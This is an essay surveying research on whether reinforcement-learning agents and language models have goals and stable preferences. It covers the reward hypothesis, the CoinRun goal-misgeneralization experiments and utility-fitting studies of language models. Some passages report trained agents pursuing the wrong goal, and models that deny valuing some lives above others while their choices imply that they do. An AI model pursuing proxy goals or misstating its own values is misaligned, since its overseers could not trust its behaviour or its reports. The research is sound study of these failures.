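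*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even a model-free program can have intentions, although intending something is commonly thought to involve planning. A reply to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* accepts that model-based programs are typically goal-directed, since they search for a course of action with high reward, but objects to equating the two. This seems sensible, because a model-free program with enough varied experience could handle many changes without planning. The devaluation test detects whether a system can use new information about an outcome before experiencing the action's new result, and a system can be effective without this ability.

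Butlin's condition also makes the right kind of history necessary for having a goal. If an engineer copied the trained robot's parameters into a new machine, the copy would behave identically but would not have learned anything, so it would not meet the condition. A mentalist who cares only about what now causes the choice would treat the two machines alike. That seems more plausible if the aim is to predict what they will do next.

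### The axiom that rewards need

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

We can describe a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds. But calculating the reward may require remembering the whole history so far.

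Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom says that the difference in utility between them keeps its direction and shrinks, or stays the same, by a factor that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

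The axiom refers only to preferences. When γ(t) = 1, it requires an even chance of "t, then A" or B to be exactly as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A, so the chooser doesn't mind whether the extra step t delays A or B.

To see why this gives a Markov reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Then "t, then B" is t, and the equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). So the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

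A diner who likes variety shows what the fifth axiom excludes.

| Meal | Utility |
|---|---|
| Apple | 1.0 |
| Banana | 0.7 |
| Apple, then apple | 1.2 |
| Apple, then banana | 1.7 |

On its own, an apple is better than a banana by 0.3. After an apple, another apple is worse than a banana by 0.5, so the discount γ(t) would have to be negative. The diner's preferences over whole meals could satisfy all four original axioms, yet no Markov reward for eating each fruit would represent them. The problem disappears if each observation includes the last fruit eaten. The reward can then be 0.2 for a second apple and 0.7 for a banana after an apple, which gives the right totals without discounting.

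The uniqueness result also differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. We can multiply every reward by a positive number without changing the preferences, but we can't in general add a constant to every reward. Adding one preserves the preferences when all histories have the same length, but otherwise a positive constant favours longer histories.

Since the five axioms include Completeness, the reward hypothesis excludes the person who has no preference between the egg and the wedding album. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about incomparable and incommensurable goals in general. It recommends more care about where the hypothesis applies, since the hypothesis has been a very productive guide to research.

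### Behaviours that no standard reward picks out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied whether a designer can express a task as a reward function. Suppose the designer considers some policies acceptable and the rest unacceptable. A reward function expresses this task if the acceptable policies all earn the maximum and every other policy earns less. For some tasks, no Markov reward can do this. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable and the program observes only its position.

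A smaller example, based on one of theirs, shows why. A robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, whichever buttons it presses, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to use different colours in the two rooms. Let K be the total discounted reward for always pressing red in the kitchen, and k the total for always pressing blue there. Let H and h be the corresponding totals for the hall.

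| Kitchen | Hall | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | K + h | Yes |
| Blue | Red | k + H | Yes |
| Red | Red | K + H | No |
| Blue | Blue | k + h | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to K + k + H + h, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses. If the robot could observe which button it last pressed, a reward for changing colour would solve the problem. As with Shah's construction, the result depends heavily on what we include in the description.

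Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a reward function for a task or shows that none exists. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they tested 200 random tasks at each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by a reward function, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made up of several numbers can single out any set of deterministic policies.

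Bowling and colleagues object that a purely behavioural definition of a task can create artificial failures. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the designer cares what the program would do in a state it can never reach. The objection seems fair for that example, but not for the robot with the buttons, which visits both rooms.

These results all concern which goals a designer can express with a reward function. Even if the function expresses the designer's goal perfectly, a program trained on it may prefer something else.

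### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained systems will not, in general, value reward for its own sake. He also argues that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas reward changes the program that receives it.

In Turner's example, a robot puts away rubbish, and someone then presses a button that gives it reward. The reward strengthens whatever processes led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that it could also get reward by pressing the button itself. Training has never strengthened thoughts about reward, so the robot has no reason to want to press the button. It can even foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting away rubbish.

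Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a program gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly care about other things.

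Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the best policy don't change this, in his view, because they hold only if it tries everything. A person might get an enormous reward from a drug on the other side of the world but never develop a desire for it, because they have never taken it. The greedy robot that never opens the door is in the same position.

Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether a system reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He admits that people are some evidence against his view, since he thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He predicts only that reward will not be the main thing a trained system values.

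How far Turner's argument extends depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. One example is a planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. After such training, researchers can delete the reward function without changing the policy's behavior. Turner's argument is convincing for these systems but weaker for language models, which have already learned about reward from text before any training on reward begins.

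*Two notions of a goal* suggests a compromise in which reward measures success and target states are what a system learns to pursue. A system that keeps learning has to weigh pursuing its present targets against exploring for better ones, and the essay argues that we can't explain this trade-off without treating reward as something the system optimizes. This is persuasive for a learner that explores deliberately, but the greedy lever learner keeps learning without ever making the trade-off.

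### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of a trained system that stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right end.

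The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, but nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Similarly, an observer can't always infer a reward function from behaviour.

The program did miss the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that trained on 100,000 levels, found a similar small advantage of 3.63%, and suggests that the program may just have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The program reportedly learned to pursue the coin under another method, which let it keep learning in the new levels without any reward information.

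The program had two parts. During training, a "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from each situation, and an "actor" learned to choose actions that the critic rated highly. Of the two, the critic is more like a stored utility function, so Langosco and colleagues checked what it had learned. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

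This is a problem for a mentalist who hopes to find a chooser's preferences by locating a signal of value. The critic's signal helped train the actor, but the actor did not follow it in the new conditions. Finding a signal of value doesn't show that it causes the choice, and the same is true of the neurons that track the value of juice.

In other games, programs learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and was trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It seemed to have learned to pursue keys, which were only a means of opening chests.

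Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau's comparison of agents with devices to a simple maze. The method assigned a probability above 99.9% of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. On the predictive view, then, a program that pursues the wrong goal can be as clearly an agent as one that pursues the right goal.

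These experiments used small networks in simple games. They show that such failures can happen, but provide little evidence about how often they happen in the much larger systems companies have trained since.

### Whether training on outcomes makes outcomes matter

Shah argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One reply was that training would stop a system from paying to trade in a circle, like the pizza customer, because a system with that habit would do badly in any environment that grades it on later results. One commenter split the reply into two steps: training on outcomes makes outcomes matter to the system, and a capable system to which outcomes matter will pursue them consistently.

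Discounting can train a program not to run in circles. If a three-step detour delays a coin worth 10, the discounted reward falls to 7.29, and the update rule will gradually favour the direct route. But training discourages only the detours that the program makes during training. It also reinforces any behaviour that produces the reward, whether or not the program represents the outcome. The door robot takes an efficient route to the apple, even though its estimate for the door does not represent apples.

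CoinRun is direct evidence that the first step does not hold in general. Programs trained on reaching the coin learned to pursue a different outcome. Varying the coin's position helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the programs became much better at going to it in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the program then found it anywhere in the level. Training on an outcome therefore seems to make that outcome matter to the agent to the extent that training separates it from everything that usually accompanies it.

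In another exchange in the comments, one commenter imagined a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about money and just want prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up many easy profits. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money, so more consistent traders would set the prices. Both points seem right. Competition can make the market as a whole more consistent without changing what any pupil wants. Training, by contrast, changes the program itself, but only in ways that affect the reward.

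### Stable across time, situations and retraining

Preferences can be stable across time, across situations or through further training, and programs trained on reward do differently on each.

Once training ends, a program with a fixed policy is stable over time because nothing in it changes. If it stores a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number, its choices among those options in any one state also fit a utility function. This is a modest result, since a look-up table could do the same. A program that keeps learning lacks even this stability. The lever learner's reward function never changed, but its ranking of the levers reversed after seven presses.

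Whether a preference is stable across situations depends on what we take it to be a preference for. The CoinRun program had no stable preference for coins, but its tendency to go right was very stable and lasted when the coin moved and the wall gave way. We can't tell whether a program prefers coins or tends to go right by testing it only where it trained. Langosco and colleagues found that a maze program trained with cheese in slightly different places near one corner still headed for that corner. Location stopped guiding it only when the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

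Retraining is the hardest test of whether an agent's preferences are stable. DQN reached human level on many Atari games, but it trained on each game separately, and Butlin notes that it lost its ability to play one game when it trained on another. Starting again from different random numbers made less difference in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, since the programs misgeneralized consistently. Changing a small share of the training levels changed what the programs pursued, so it depended on those levels as well as the reward.

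## Whether language models have preferences that guide what they do

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies usually train it further to act as an assistant. It can choose between any two outcomes that someone can describe, while the programs that learned to reach coins or open chests had only a few to choose between. Researchers have given language models thousands of these choices. They disagree about whether a single ranking of outcomes fits a model's choices, and about whether that ranking affects anything else the model does.

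### Fitting scores to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because a model may favour an option just for coming first. The answers, which Mazeika and colleagues call stated preferences, had no consequences, so they are more like replies to a survey than a monkey's choices between juices.

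They then fitted a random utility model. Each outcome x has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much the score varies from one question to the next. The model behaves as if it drew a score for each outcome and picked the higher one. The chance that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

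Suppose a model picks $5,000 over a parrot 16 times out of 20, and a parrot over a coffee mug 14 times out of 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set every variance to 0.5, which makes the bottom of the fraction 1. Since Φ(0.84) is 80% and Φ(0.52) is 70%, we can give the mug a score of 0, the parrot 0.52 and the money 1.36. These scores predict that the model will pick the money over the mug 91% of the time, or about 18 times out of 20. If it does, one set of scores fits all three pairs. If it usually picks the mug, its choices form a cycle, and no scores will fit.

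Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores to about 9,000 of these pairs and used them to predict choices in other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy tended to be higher for models that did better on a standard multiple-choice exam (a correlation of 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random answers.

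Larger models also fit expected utility theory more closely than smaller ones. The score for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was nearer to the average of the scores for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues also say that preferences become more complete as models grow, because larger models answer more decisively. This evidence is weak because the models had to choose, which can hide a preferential gap.

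They also trained a simple formula, in three models, to predict an outcome's score from the model's internal activity as it processed the description. The formula did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the largest it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. Like the activity of neurons that follow a monkey's indifference curves, this activity may function as value. But language models are trained on text containing many opinions about what is good and bad, so the activity might only reflect how desirable people generally consider an outcome.

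### Cycles that ordinary noise does not explain

A random utility model treats every inconsistency as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two. In the example above, the language model should pick the money over the mug at least 80% of the time.

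Chawla and colleagues gave seven models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings. They measured how far, on average, the choices fell short of the condition, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the single ranking that fitted best.

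The real shortfall was nearly always larger than the simulated ones, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to about 9 percentage points. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

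The test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have average scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, with a variance of 0.5 for x and y but 8.5 for z. The formula then predicts that the model will pick x over y 84% of the time but x over z only 69% of the time, which violates the condition even though both figures come from a single ranking. Unequal variances can't make a model's majority choices form a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore better evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is.

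Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and may use a different one for each answer. Its choices can then form a cycle, as the votes of Guala's hiring committee did. The researchers fitted up to five rankings to each set of choices, and allowed for some answers being random. They then calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if the model uses two rankings equally often but only 1.4 if it uses one of them for 90% of its answers.

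| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The numbers close to 5 are rough because five was the maximum and the method was less reliable on simulated data with that many rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for all three tasks in the table but about three for the jokes. For most combinations of model and task, several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one.

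The factual tasks make it harder to interpret these rankings as sets of values. DeepSeek-R1's most common ranking of the 50 cities by size put Denver 41st, while two less common ones put it third. The model probably doesn't have conflicting preferences about Denver's size. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to confusion about particular items and the moral ones to a plurality of values. That may be right, but both sets of results show the same statistical pattern, so we can't use the pattern to determine which explanation applies. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings, and that noise correlated across items could look similar.

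Having several rankings also can't fully explain the excess shortfall. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking for half-lives, but its excess shortfall was 4.1 percentage points, about twice that of GPT-OSS 20B, which needed two. Unequal noise might explain some of this.

### Making one outcome better

Another way to test a ranking is to improve one outcome and see whether the model's choices change accordingly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, adapted outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into 100 "ladders" of seven steps, each step better than the last. An invented example might start with a nurse visiting a town once a month and end with the town getting a hospital. A model has intransitive preferences if it prefers the nurse to a parrot, the parrot to the hospital, and the hospital to the nurse.

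Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model chose each step at least as often as the one below it. Choosing the fourth step 10 times out of 20 and the fifth 9 times was enough to fail. Across 16 versions of various models, the pass rate averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When shown two steps from the same ladder side by side, however, models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which step was better.

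This conflicts less with the 92% accuracy for GPT-4o than it may seem to. Each ladder has six upward steps, so if the chance of a dip at each were 8%, only 61% of the ladders would pass.

The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because a model that ignored the improvements and always gave the same answer would pass every time. Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, chose the higher steps barely more often than the lower ones, so some of its passes probably came from improvements that made no difference to its choices.

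Ajayi and colleagues found no steady increase with size among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Letting the models reason before answering helped more.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model, and GLM-4.5's pass rate fell with reasoning from 79.5% to 70.7%. Comparing models of different sizes also doesn't cleanly test Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale, because developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones. Failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and least common for outcomes about saving lives and species.

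### The scores behind a single answer

For some models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly and don't need to ask the same question many times. A language model writes in small units called tokens. Before each one, it computes a score for every token it could write and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores for "A" and "B" are s_A and s_B, then at the standard setting the chance of answering A rather than B is

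P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two options have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax rule gives the first a 73% chance of being chosen. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard random utility model. But a random utility model automatically fits the choices on any single question, much as Shah's construction fits any behaviour. The substantive claim is that the difference between two options' scores stays the same from one question to the next.

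Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. For example, one option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models almost always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk, ranked investments transitively, and changed their preference at some point as an option gradually improved. All the models were averse to risk, though to different degrees.

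The models did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features affected the scores. In one, both labels stood for the same investment, so the model should have chosen each half the time, but the label or its position could affect the probabilities. In the other, adding a third investment that was worse than both others could change the odds between those two. For example, if it raised the difference between their scores from 1 to 1.5, the odds would rise from 2.7:1 to 4.5:1, and the model would seem to prefer the same investment more strongly. A third option had a similar effect on starlings' choices.

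A model passes the test that Buchanan and Foster call completeness just by answering with one of the options offered. It can do this without having any preference between them, so the test doesn't test Completeness in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

Context affects choices between ordinary purchases too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure rather than practical use. Some of this is reasonable, since a special treat and a routine purchase are arguably different outcomes. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account also raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify. People show similar effects.

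These experiments suggest that a single ranking is a good approximation of many models' choices. How well it fits depends on the options, as it did for the worm, which chose consistently between foods but not between smells. The models almost perfectly ranked investments that differed in two numbers, but their choices formed cycles when the options were people to sacrifice.

### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

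A ranking can predict a model's answers to questions about preference without influencing anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They first fitted scores for seven models in four areas: lives saved in various countries, lives saved in various religious groups, animals saved, and political policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

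The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two prompts in each pair set the same task, but one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, without seeing what the prompts had offered.

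The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt made a clear difference.

| Comparison | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for a strong effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
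| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeals for effort show that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. An appeal added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a report on a technical failure, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. The preferred outcomes had almost no effect on the length of either.

Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some simpler explanations. Pairs with a larger gap between the two scores showed no larger effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, since appeals for effort produced much better work than the ordinary prompt, while a preferred outcome produced work no better than that prompt.

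The result is good evidence against a large effect on quality, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since the interval extends to 53.6%. In three of the four areas, both outcomes were benefits, such as saving people from one country or another, and a person might prefer one of them but work equally hard for either. This can't fully explain the result, though, because the preferred outcomes also did no better than a competition with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

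### Advice, refusals and games

Models' rankings predict some of their other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The match with donation advice is unsurprising, because asking where to donate is similar to asking which cause is better. Refusals are more informative, because they change what the model does as well as what it says. But training a model to refuse certain requests could also teach it to rank the corresponding outcomes low, in which case neither the ranking nor the refusal would cause the other.

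Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted score when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The ranking therefore extends beyond questions with two labelled options, but the evidence is still limited to stated choices.

The link between models' measured preferences and their actions is weaker in games with another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that models showed in standard questionnaires with those that best explained their moves in games. Models appeared to care more about the other player's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. A model's direct statements can also conflict with the preferences implied by its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models,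 when asked outright, denied valuing some groups' lives above others, but their choices between pairs of outcomes implied that they did.

### Why the offers might have failed

One possibility is that the models didn't believe the offer. A person who knew a competition was imaginary would have little reason to write a better essay for it, however much they cared about the prize. The models did write worse when success would supposedly fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they could have done so without believing the offer. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a model could have learned to respond badly to any text that mentions them.

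The models may instead have believed the offer and cared about the outcome, but had no tendency to write better for a reward. An appeal for effort specifies what kind of text to produce, while a model given an offer has to infer that better writing would help. Developers also want an assistant to work equally well for everyone, so training may have discouraged it from working harder for causes it ranks highly. The quality of its writing would then resemble a habit, in that it wouldn't depend on how much the model valued the outcome.

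The remaining explanation is that the ranking is a judgement and not a want. Someone can judge that one figure skater is better than another without caring who wins. The factual tasks make this plausible for language models, because the same kind of question produces rankings of cities by population, and nobody thinks those rankings show what the models want. Zhou and Ackerman favour a similar conclusion, arguing that the choices don't reveal desires that motivate the models. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation, but also with the other two.

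### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by making the outcomes real and measuring both what a model chooses to do and how well it does it. Suppose a model has to check records for errors, and finishing the job sends real money to a charity. In the first part, the model sees several payments arrive in an account it can inspect, and researchers ask how likely it thinks the next payment is to arrive. It then chooses between two equally long jobs that benefit different charities, one high in its ranking and one low. In the second part, the researchers assign the job, and the model can check as many extra records as it likes, each adding a fixed amount to the payment.

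| Explanation | Choice between jobs | Additional records checked |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't believe the earlier offers | Favours the preferred charity | More for the preferred charity |
| Its effort doesn't respond to incentives | Favours the preferred charity | The same for both |
| Its ranking is only a judgement | Favours neither | The same for both |

Repeating both parts with payments that the model is told are imaginary would further test the explanation in the first row. If that explanation is correct, both effects should disappear.

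A model might choose the job for the preferred charity only because it treats the choice as another question about which charity is better. To make this less likely, the researchers could label the jobs by colour, let the model learn which charity each colour supports, and then swap the charities, as in a devaluation test. They could also make the job for the preferred charity longer, so that choosing it requires more work. If the model's judgement about the charities reliably guided its choices in these tests, that judgement would function as a preference.

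Researchers could go further and change the ranking itself. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The same method could be used to reverse a model's answers about two charities, with training that didn't mention work. If the model then also did more work for the charity it had previously ranked lower, a single state would probably produce both the answers and the work. If only the answers changed, the ranking would only describe how the model answers questions of that kind.
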